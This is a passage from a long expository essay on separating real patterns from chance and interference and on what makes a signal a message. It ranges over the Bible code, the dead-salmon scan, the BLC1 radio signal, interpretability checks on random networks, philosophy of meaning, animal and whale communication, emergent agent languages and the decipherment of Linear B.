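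New data gave a more direct test. Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history who had not seen the original lists, compiled names for the 32 rabbis using his own judgement. The best of the four measures gave an unremarkable value of 0.233. A set of 26 new rabbis gave 0.404. Emanuel then studied the earlier list of 34 and tried to follow its practices for a corrected version of the second list, which gave 0.254. McKay and colleagues pointed out some remaining differences in style, and after Emanuel revised his names, the value fell to 0.017, or about 0.07 after correction for the four measures. This was still not significant, but a few changes of style had made the uncorrected value 15 times smaller.

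### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared related to the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts the experiment as a warning to people who study neural networks.

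A brain scan is divided into many small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. With 50,000 voxels and a p-value threshold of 0.001, about 50 would pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show what happens without it. The salmon served as a null model because it was dead and could not have responded to the pictures. In a living volunteer, the same false positives could have looked like a discovery.

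### The radio signal BLC1

In April and May 2019, Breakthrough Listen, a search for signs of technology beyond the Earth, recorded 26 hours of observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, with the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports a search of these recordings for very narrow signals, including ones that drifted slowly in frequency, as those of a transmitter on a moving planet would. The software found 4,172,702 hits.

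The telescope had alternated between the star and other points in the sky to remove interference. A transmission from the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, but strong signals from nearby equipment usually leak in wherever the telescope points. Only 5,160 hits appeared in repeated observations of the star but not in the observations between them. Further checks left one, a signal near 982 MHz that became known as BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1".

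The radio signal BLC1 was interference, though it first looked promising. It was less than 4 Hz wide, narrower than any known natural source can produce, it drifted smoothly in frequency over five hours, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) searched the same recordings at other frequencies for signals that had drifted in proportion to BLC1 at the same time. Of 111 matches, 36 had shapes very similar to BLC1's, and another search found 27 mirror images that drifted the opposite way. All of these also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the target star, so they were interference.

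BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of 2.000004 MHz, close to the frequency of a common type of electronic clock. This spacing suggested that the signals came from mixing in a circuit, where two signals can create copies of themselves at the sums and differences of their frequencies. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 was produced this way, although they did not identify the devices responsible. Observations of the star in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 did not find BLC1 again.

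Pointing the telescope away from the star had failed to expose BLC1 as interference, partly because of the observing schedule. The observers were mainly interested in flares from the star, so they watched it for 30 minutes at a time and other targets for only five. Most of those targets were also bright radio sources. Together, these differences made a faint signal about three times harder to detect away from the star. BLC1 was on average about 18 times as strong as the noise, so it would have dropped to about six times in those observations, below the software's threshold of ten. A closer inspection should still have revealed it, yet Sheikh and colleagues found only one doubtful trace. They inferred that BLC1's strength had happened to vary in step with the telescope's movements. That would be very unlikely for a signal chosen at random. But there may have been hundreds of these mixing products,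 with strengths that varied in different ways, and the search picked out the one that looked most like a distant source.

### Readable features in random networks

An AI model contains far more numbers to search than a brain scan does. Méloux and colleagues took BERT, an early language model from Google, and erased what it had learned by replacing its trained settings with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation were correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing on sentences it had not been trained on.

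Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random network contains information about the text it receives. It generally produces different numbers for "dreadful" and "delightful", and a probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews. So the probe may have found a real pattern, which correcting for multiple tests would not necessarily remove. Concluding that the network had learned about sentiment would still be a mistake.

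A probe needs a researcher to choose a property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces its own list of candidate features. It is a small network based on the idea that a model can store more features than it has numbers in an activation if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. The autoencoder tries to rebuild an activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

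Each d is a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and each z is the strength of one feature. The number of features, m, is often 32 or more times the length of the activation. In its standard form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes using many features at once, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a less accurate copy. For the word "Paris", the autoencoder might use one direction that is active for many cities and another for things related to France.

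Those descriptions come from outside the autoencoder. Usually, a separate language model reads passages in which a feature is active and proposes a description, such as "names of cities". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other examples. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion settings, and on the same models with random settings. The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, although the gap was wider for small models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random input each time a word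 appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation, and the score fell nearly to chance.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the random models, features at every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. A feature that is active only for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and can score very well even if the model has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. They did not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing real.

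In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoders and left the trained language models unchanged. Some autoencoders had directions fixed at random values, some had directions that could move only a limited way from a random start, and in others the directions that determine when each feature is active were random. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of how precisely the features can be used to edit a model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. However, the directions with limited movement could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

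Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction of activations is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features behind them.

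### The randomised-network test

Méloux and colleagues argue that these failures have a deeper cause than missing corrections. Many questions about neural networks are *non-identifiable*, meaning that rival explanations fit the available observations equally well. A network may also have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so if a researcher disables a part that seems essential, another may take over. The more explanations a method allows, the more likely it is that a false one will fit.

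They nevertheless propose a simple test for the most obvious errors. A researcher analyses the trained network, then repeats the analysis on many copies with random settings:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues applied this method to trained BERT, using 20 random copies for comparison. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better on trained BERT than on the random networks in the middle layers, though by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. The method can therefore confirm a finding as well as reject one.

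With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats every copy. BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which would require at least 239 random copies.

More copies would make the test more precise, but Méloux and colleagues would still call it "a very low bar". A result that passes probably depends on something the network learned, but the test does not show what that was or whether the network uses it. A sentiment probe might pass because the network keeps a rough count of pleasant and unpleasant words. To rule that out, a researcher would need to compare the probe with a model that only counts words. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test explanations against meaningful alternatives like this one and to state how uncertain the chosen explanation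 is.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Patterns that the method finds even when the property is absent | Explanations that the null model does not represent |
| Correction for multiple tests | A best result that is only the luckiest of many | Attempts that nobody counted |
| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Choices made to suit the results | Artefacts that fit the hypothesis |
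| Held-out test | Readings fitted to accidents in the original material | Artefacts that also occur in the new material |
| Pointing the instrument elsewhere | Interference that is present in every direction | Interference that changes when the instrument moves |

A null model gives a fair comparison only if researchers repeat the whole search on it. Witztum and colleagues had also used *War and Peace* as a control, but with the names they had chosen for Genesis. If those names were tuned to Genesis, they would do well in Genesis and poorly in *War and Peace* even if neither book contained a code. McKay and colleagues chose new names for *War and Peace*, which gave it the same advantage that Genesis had.

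Critics also have to account for how many tests they run. McKay and colleagues tried the two original lists of rabbis on the other four books of the Torah, using four measures, which produced 32 results. One list gave a value of 0.0046 in Numbers, which would look like evidence of a code if it were the only result, but the value corrected for all 32 is about 0.15.

Fixing the rules in advance limits the choices that a statistical correction cannot account for. For another experiment, McKay and two colleagues published mechanical rules for pairing the rabbis with their years of birth and death, leaving little room to adjust the data later. The rules produced six p-values for each list, and the smallest were 0.050 and 0.053. Six independent tests will produce at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower by chance about a quarter of the time.

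A held-out test is especially useful when a decoder can fit almost anything it has already seen. It would not have exposed the random version of BERT, though, because the probe also worked on new sentences. The researchers had to change the network instead, much as a radio astronomer turns the telescope away from a star.

Turning one telescope back and forth leaves gaps in which interference can change. Sheikh and colleagues recommend observing from two distant sites at once, such as Parkes and the MeerKAT array in South Africa. Both can observe Proxima Centauri together for about four and a half hours at a time, and interference local to one site would be unlikely to appear at the other.

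## What makes a signal a message

Ruling out chance and interference shows that a pattern comes from the source being studied, but not that it is a message. The Cambridge astronomers had ruled out both for the first pulsar and still had to decide whether anyone was sending the pulses. Philosophers have proposed three main accounts of what distinguishes a message from other informative patterns: an intention behind it, a stable habit shared by sender and receiver, or a history of selection.

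### Grice and intention

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the verb "to mean". If someone's spots mean measles, then he has measles, though a doctor can misread the spots. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor rang them by mistake and it isn't. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural.

Grice then tried to define what the conductor does. Wanting to cause a belief is not enough. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect him, but this is not telling the detective anything, as writing him a letter would be. Wanting the intention to be obvious is not enough either. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and to see that he wanted this, but the head would have convinced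 her even if she had not recognized his intention.

Grice reached his solution by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A husband who sees a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife will become suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the artist wanted to inform him and wasn't just doodling. So, for Grice, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience *by means of* the audience recognizing that intention.

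This definition fits human conversation well, but it requires a sender with intentions about other minds, which few people would attribute to a bee. Grice thought that we usually judge intentions by what people normally do and what they evidently want, so we know that a man shouting "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. The definition is therefore also hard to apply to an unknown source, because we may not know what it normally does or what it wants.

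### Signalling games

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals that start with no meaning can acquire one. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) showed that the players don't need to be rational, because evolution or simple learning can produce the same result.

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine sets the game in colonial America, where British invasions are equally likely to come by land or by sea. A church sexton can see which is coming, but the colonists can't. Suppose he can show one lantern or two, and they can defend the road or the shore. Both sides gain only if the defence matches the invasion. Each side has four possible strategies, and the table shows how often each combination succeeds:

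| Sexton's strategy | One: road, two: shore | One: shore, two: road | Always road | Always shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two combinations that always succeed are what Lewis called *signalling systems*. In each, either side would do worse by changing its strategy alone. One lantern is no more suitable for land than for sea, so the choice between the two systems is a convention. If the sexton always shows one lantern and the colonists always defend the road, neither side would gain or lose by changing alone, so their strategies can drift.

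Skyrms modelled evolution in a large population with the equation

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U]

where p(A) is the share of the population that uses strategy A, U(A) is that strategy's average payoff and U is the average for everyone. To keep the model simple, he left out the strategies that ignore the invasion or the lanterns. Suppose 60% of sextons use "one for land" and 60% of colonists respond to one lantern by defending the road. Sextons with the first strategy succeed 60% of the time, while the average for all sextons is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The first strategy therefore spreads, which makes the matching response more profitable for the colonists, and so on until everyone uses the same system. Almost every starting mixture ends in one system or the other.

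Individuals can also learn a system by trial and error. The sexton has one urn for each type of invasion, containing a ball for each signal, and the colonists have one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each defence. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn to decide what to do, and after a success returns it with another of the same kind. A first success raises the chance of making the same choice next time from 1/2 to 2/3. Skyrms cites a proof that this procedure leads to a signalling system with probability one, although neither player thinks about strategy.

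The game also shows that measuring information isn't enough to tell whether communication succeeds. If the sexton shows one lantern for land and the colonists respond by defending the shore, the lanterns carry a full bit about the invasion and a full bit about the defence, yet every defence fails. An observer who recorded only the correlations would see a perfect code. To recognise the failure, the observer also has to know what is good for the players.

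### Millikan and function

An account based on correlation alone also has difficulty explaining mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. If beliefs meant whatever caused them, Joan's would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would be true, and no belief could be wrong.

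The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this problem by basing meaning on function. An organ's function is what earlier organs of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them, so a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. In *A Bet With Peacocke* (2021), Millikan applies the idea to the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. In most of the past cases where the dance helped bees survive, one fixed rule matched the dance to the nectar's location. That rule gives the dance its meaning, so a dance that points to a field with no nectar is false.

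A false dance is still false if the bees that follow it find nectar by luck, whether they come across some on the way or the wind blows them towards it. The dance also doesn't represent everything that its success requires. The bees need decent weather too, but they can't vary the dance to show the weather, so the dance doesn't represent it. Millikan requires both a producer that evolved to make signals according to the rule and a consumer that evolved to use them.

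Selection in this sense can include learning and the copying of customs, and it can even cover something new. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that a word has one purpose because people have kept reusing it, and may have another because of what a particular speaker wants. A common objection is that history should not matter so much. If an exact copy of a bee came into existence by accident, its dance would mean nothing on Millikan's account, even if real bees followed it to nectar.

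### Smoke, an ant and the waves

| Case | Grice | Signalling game | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from a cooking fire | No | No | No |
| An ant's track that looks like Churchill | No | No | No |
| Words traced by waves on sand | No | No | No |
| A bee's dance | No | Yes | Yes |
| A drawing made once to inform someone | Yes | Not yet | Yes, through the artist's purpose |

Chimney smoke is a natural sign in Grice's sense, and such signs often work only locally. A hunter may correctly identify some tracks as quail tracks, even though pheasants make identical ones in the next valley. Smoke can become a message, though. If the householder starts burning damp leaves whenever visitors are welcome, and continues because visitors come, the smoke will eventually satisfy all three accounts.

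In Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam argued that resemblance, however close, is not enough to make the line a depiction of Churchill, since the ant has never seen him and did not intend to draw anything.

In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave leaving lines of a Wordsworth poem on a beach. They argued that accidental marks would only resemble words. Another view is that the marks would be English words with their usual meanings, even though nobody had used them to say anything. Either way, a walker who found "HELP" in the sand would be right to look for a person, because waves almost never produce those marks. But she can see how unlikely the coincidence is only because she reads English, and she might mistake the same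 plea in an unfamiliar script for crab tracks.

Skyrms rejects Grice's division between natural and non-natural meaning. He thinks all meaning is natural and that conventions are products of evolution and learning. When the source is unknown, it seems best to count signals shaped by selection as messages, along with signals sent intentionally. Requiring Gricean intentions would exclude most animal communication before anyone studied it.

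### Behavioural tests

An observer can't tell from a recording what the sender intended or how the signal evolved, but can test some of the consequences of each. In a *playback* experiment, researchers play a recorded signal when its usual cause is absent and watch how receivers respond. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler (1980) did this with wild vervet monkeys in Kenya, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Leopard calls made the monkeys run into trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down. No predator was present, so the calls themselves must have caused the different responses.

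*Teleosemantics (2016)* uses Millikan's account to argue that how monkeys respond to a call determines what makes it true. If they respond by climbing, the call is true when climbing would help them survive. This does not settle whether the call means "leopard!" or "climb!". Millikan thinks that simple signals describe and instruct at the same time, so the call may mean both. The calls are also less specific than they first appeared, since Tabitha Price and colleagues (2015) found that vervets use some very similar calls during fights.

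Playback experiments test only how the receiver responds. A zebra would probably run from a recording of a lion's footsteps, even though lions don't walk in order to warn zebras. Researchers also check whether the sender takes account of its audience. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) put a model snake in the path of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Chimpanzees that saw it were more likely to give alarm calls if their companions had not seen the snake or heard earlier calls. Fear alone would not easily explain this, since the snake was equally frightening in both cases.

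Another sign that a sender has a goal is that it keeps signaling until the goal is met. Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne (2007) had people respond to captive orangutans' requests by giving them all of the food they wanted, half of it, or a different food. After getting half, the animals tended to repeat the gestures that had partly worked, and after getting the wrong food, they switched to new ones. Persistence does not require a mind, though, since a computer resends data until another machine acknowledges it. The computer has no beliefs about the other machine, but its signals are messages because engineers designed them to be.

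### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange *codas*, bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analyses 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales in the eastern Caribbean. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues described them as combinations of 18 rhythms, five tempos and two other features, also named after musical terms. *Rubato* is a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas, and an *ornament* is an extra click at the end of a coda. They found at least 143 combinations that occurred frequently.

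Tests against several null models showed that the new features of sperm whale codas were not just random variation. Neighbouring codas from one whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. When two whales overlapped, their codas differed by 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same type. This suggests that the whales hear small changes in timing and follow them. After one whale used an ornament, the other was also more likely to start, pause or stop calling.

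Sharma and colleagues estimated that the system could carry up to twice as much information as the 21 types, which allow at most 5 bits per coda. If every rhythm could occur with every tempo, with or without an ornament, and with rising, falling or constant length, there would be 540 combinations, or about 9 bits. The 143 common combinations would give about 7 bits if they were equally frequent, but they aren't. These figures are upper limits on how much information a coda could carry. They don't show that codas are messages, since a pianist can also play a huge number of distinguishable chords without telling anyone anything.

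The sound of the clicks varies too. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, analysed 1,214 codas and found two kinds, one with a single strong resonance below 10 kHz and one with two. They named these "a" and "i" by analogy with human vowels. The clicks within a coda were almost always the same kind, although a whale could change between codas. They argued that an accidental effect, such as the whale's movement, would have mixed the two kinds within a coda. The consistency is good evidence that the vocal apparatus has two distinct states, but they accepted that whales may not use the difference to convey anything.

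A newer study by Beguš's group, described in ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*, examined 3,948 codas from 15 whales. The "a" codas were longer than the "i" codas, and neighbouring sounds influenced each other, as they do in speech. *Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) found order on a larger scale in 1,952 codas, where the last two codas predicted the next one better than the last alone did. As with humpback song, these patterns don't show what any part conveys.

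There is better evidence that codas convey something about identity. Sperm whales live in clans, and different clans favour different codas. That alone might be like a regional accent, which reveals where a speaker grew up without the speaker intending it. But Taylor Hersh and colleagues (2022) found that the codas characteristic of each Pacific clan differed more where clans overlapped, while other codas showed no such trend. This would not be expected if the codas had merely drifted apart, as accents can. It suggests that whales use these codas to mark their clan, which would make the codas messages by selection.

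Researchers have begun to look for other meanings by studying how calls change with circumstances. *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026), from National Geographic, covers one such study by Project CETI, a non-profit that hopes to translate the codas. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that, near ships, several whales left shorter gaps between clicks and used one click pattern more than another. The whales could be telling each other about the ship, but they could also be agitated, or adjusting to the noise as people do in a loud restaurant. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to play the altered codas to whales with no ship nearby.

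Sharma and colleagues did no playback experiments, though they said that establishing meanings would require them. They explained that researchers first need to understand the structure well enough to change one feature at a time, and that careless experiments could have lasting effects on a small and vulnerable population. Without playback experiments, nobody can tell whether a whale that hears rubato learns anything from it or only keeps time with it.

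### Signals invented by trained agents

Computer scientists can build Lewis's game with neural networks and inspect both players. In a typical version, one network sees a picture and sends a symbol, and another uses the symbol to choose that picture from several. Training rewards both when the choice is right. The symbols start with no meaning, so any meaning they acquire must come from the training.

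In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Ryan Lowe and colleagues warned against inferring communication from the sender's behavior alone. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each could send a signal before acting. The signals often matched what the sender went on to do, yet had almost no effect on the receiver. One cause was that the same network layers produced both the signal and the action, so the two were related even when neither agent used the signal. Lowe and colleagues recommended changing the signal artificially and measuring whether the receiver's action changes, as in playback experiments with monkeys.

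Agents can also communicate successfully about something other than what the researchers had in mind. In *How Agents See Things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni studied agents that had learned a game in which they identified photographs of everyday objects. The agents could still play the game when random visual noise replaced the photographs. Their symbols evidently stood for low-level differences between images, perhaps in the brightness of certain areas, rather than for things like dogs or chairs. Under Lewis's account these symbols are still messages, because sender and receiver coordinate, but it would be a mistake to translate one of them as "dog".

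To discourage this shortcut, Roberto Dessì, Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni (2021) gave the two agents differently cropped and recoloured versions of each photograph, so that matching small areas of brightness no longer worked. The agents could then communicate about photographs but not about noise, and their symbols corresponded better to kinds of object. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) found that agents tended to use their longest messages for the most common things, the opposite of what human languages do, because nothing in the training penalised long messages. What the game rewards therefore strongly affects what the agents' signals stand for and what form they take.

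### The octopus argument

Unlike these agents, language models learn from text that people wrote to one another. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus can get by with vague praise.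 Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers. Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the example no longer holds as a prediction about practical ability. This does not refute the argument, because the octopus had read only two people's conversation, whereas a model has read a great deal about bears. Many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller's claim was limited to systems that learn from form alone.

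A stronger reply is that text can reveal a lot about the processes behind it. Bender and Koller had also argued that a system trained only on computer code, without its inputs and outputs, could not learn what the code does. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) trained a small language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but never in between. A probe could still recover the intermediate states from the model's activations, and a control experiment indicated that the probe had not worked them out itself. The starting and final grids did give the model more than form, as a defender of the octopus argument can point out, but the model also represented intermediate states that it had never been shown.

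Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) questioned whether a word can refer to something only if its user understands it. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only through a false belief about what he discovered, but they still refer to him when they use his name, because they got the name from a community that uses it to refer to him. Unlike the marks left by the waves, a model's words also have a history in a community of speakers. A model that writes "the bridge is closed" does so because people have used those words to talk about bridges.

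A photocopier also reproduces words with a history, but nobody thinks it means them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) considered whether all of a model's text has this borrowed kind of meaning. They saw a difficulty when a model invents a new name and uses it to refer to something, because it can't borrow the reference from an earlier author. On some theories of mind, this would be limited evidence that the model has its own intentions.

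Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) used an account much like Millikan's. Training a model to predict text mainly selects for accurate prediction. Training on people's ratings, they argued, can select internal states because those states help the model get facts about the world right, and the states would then represent those facts. This training favours text that informs readers if the raters check the answers, and text that pleases readers if they reward whatever sounds right. Either way, the text exists partly because of its effect on people, so it comes close to being a message by selection, but its function would be to say something true only if the raters check the answers.

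Evidence of intention is harder to find. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, an AI company, studied how one of its models wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line with a different ending. So the model can choose words that lead to an ending it has already picked. To meet Grice's definition, it would also have to aim at an effect on a reader who recognises that aim.

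Researchers could look for this with the tests they use on animals, for example by telling a model that its reader already knows about a danger and checking whether the model leaves out the warning. Success would be weaker evidence than it was for the chimpanzees, because the model has learned from many examples of people adjusting what they wrote to what their readers knew.

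## Deciphering an unknown script or cipher from its texts

The behavioural tests for a message need a sender or receiver who can still respond. Someone trying to read a 3,000-year-old tablet has only the texts and what historians know about the people who wrote them. A cipher usually disguises a familiar language, while a lost script was not meant to hide anything but may record a language the decipherer doesn't know.

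### Linear B

Palace clerks in Crete and mainland Greece wrote Linear B on clay tablets between about 1450 and 1200 BCE. Arthur Evans dug up the first large collection at Knossos in 1900. Nobody could read the script or identify its language, and no tablet came with a translation.

The first step in deciphering Linear B was to count its signs. Alphabets usually have 20 to 40 letters, and *syllabaries*, in which each sign stands for a syllable such as ka or ti, have 50 to 100 signs. A script with a sign for every word needs hundreds or thousands. Linear B has almost 90 signs, not counting numerals and small pictures of goods, so it was probably a syllabary. Counting was difficult because two shapes may be different signs or the same sign in different handwriting. The American scholar Emmett Bennett published a reliable list of the signs in 1951.

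Alice Kober, a classicist in New York, looked for words that began alike and ended differently, and found sets of three. These are some of them, with the signs shown by their modern catalogue numbers:

| First long form | Second long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| 26-67-37-36 | 26-67-37-57 | 26-67-05 |
| 69-53-41-36 | 69-53-41-57 | 69-53-12 |
| 70-52-41-36 | 70-52-41-57 | 70-52-12 |

In the first row, the sign after 26-67 changes from 37 to 05. Kober explained this by proposing that the stem ended in a consonant. A syllabary of this kind has no sign for a consonant alone, so the last consonant of the stem has to share a sign with the first vowel of the ending. In such a script, the Latin forms *domini* and *domino* would end in the signs ni and no, which would look unrelated but share a consonant. So 37 and 05 probably share a consonant, and so do 41 and 12. The endings seem to be the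 same in every row, so 37 and 41 probably share a vowel, and so do 05 and 12.

Kober worked this out without knowing how any sign sounded, and by 1948 she had related ten signs in this way. She wrongly thought the three forms were grammatical cases of a noun, but her reasoning about shared sounds required only that the endings varied.

Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended her work to a grid of the common signs, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. A small part of it looked like this:

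| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant 1 | 37 | 05 |
| Consonant 2 | 41 | 12 |
| Consonant 3 | 30 | 52 |

The grid greatly reduced the number of guesses he had to make. Its twelve rows and five columns have room for 60 signs but involve only 17 sounds, one for each row and column. Each guess affects a whole row or column, so a wrong one soon produces nonsense.

In 1952 Ventris tried the idea that Kober's sets were Cretan towns and words derived from them, like "London" and "Londoner". One similar word was 08-73-30-12. He guessed that 08 was the vowel a because it very often began words, where a vowel has no consonant to share a sign with. Signs 06 and 37 looked like the signs for na and ti in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read, which suggested that they had the same sounds. In the grid, 30 was in the same row as 06 and the same column as 37, so it had to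 be ni. Sign 73 was also in the i column, which made the word a-?i-ni-?. This would fit Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, if the scribes had spelled it a-mi-ni-so.

If 12 was so, then 52 had to be no, since it had the consonant of ni and the vowel of so. The word 70-52-12 then ended in -no-so, and ko-no-so looked like Knossos. The same steps turned 69-53-12 into tu-ri-so, the town of Tylissos. As Ventris filled in more sound values on the grid, ordinary words began to look like an early form of Greek. He had long expected the language to be related to Etruscan, which makes it less likely that he found Greek because he was looking for it.

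The classicist A. J. Beattie raised a serious objection in 1956, arguing that Ventris needed spelling rules so loose that the supposed Greek proved little. Under these rules, scribes used the same signs for l and r and left out many consonants at the ends of syllables, so pa-te could be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all".

The best evidence for Ventris's decipherment came from a tablet he had not used. Carl Blegen excavated it at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1952, and tried Ventris's sound values on it in 1953. Beside a picture of a tripod cauldron and the number 2, he read ti-ri-po-de, Greek for two tripods, and beside another tripod and the number 1, he read the singular, ti-ri-po. Further along, the word for "four-handled" came before a drawing of a cup with four handles, "three-handled" before cups with three, and "without handles" before a cup with none. Blegen wrote to Ventris,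 "Is coincidence excluded?" It very nearly was, because loose spelling might let a reader find some Greek word in almost any group of signs, but not the word that matches the picture and number beside it, line after line.

### Bilingual texts and cribs

Ventris's place names connected the grid to something he already knew. Mint's *Cracking the code* calls such a connection an anchor and says that every deciphered ancient language has needed one, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. The most famous bilingual text is the Rosetta Stone, which carries a decree from 196 BCE in Greek and two Egyptian scripts, one of them hieroglyphic.

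Even with the Greek translation, the hieroglyphs took more than 20 years to decipher, because nobody knew which signs went with which Greek words. Names were the easiest place to start. The Greek text mentions King Ptolemy, and the hieroglyphic text has a group of signs inside an oval, which marked a royal name. In 1822 Jean-François Champollion compared this group with another in an oval on an obelisk, which he took to be Cleopatra's name. The two names share the sounds p, o and l. The sign he had taken for p came first in Ptolemy and fifth in Cleopatra, and the signs for o and l were also in the right places. The signs for t differed, so he had to suppose that two signs could have the same sound. The names gave him only sounds, but he also knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, so he could recognise ordinary words once he could pronounce them.

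Codebreakers who have no translation can guess part of one. A *crib* is a piece of *plaintext*, the original message, that the codebreaker suspects is encrypted somewhere in the text. British codebreakers in the Second World War guessed that German weather reports would contain the German word for "weather". Unlike a bilingual text, a crib may be wrong, so the codebreaker checks whether the values it gives make sense elsewhere, as the values from the name Amnisos did in the name Knossos.

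### Unicity distance

A codebreaker who finds a sensible reading needs to know whether another key would produce a different but equally sensible one. In 1949 Shannon worked out how much text it takes to make a second such reading unlikely.

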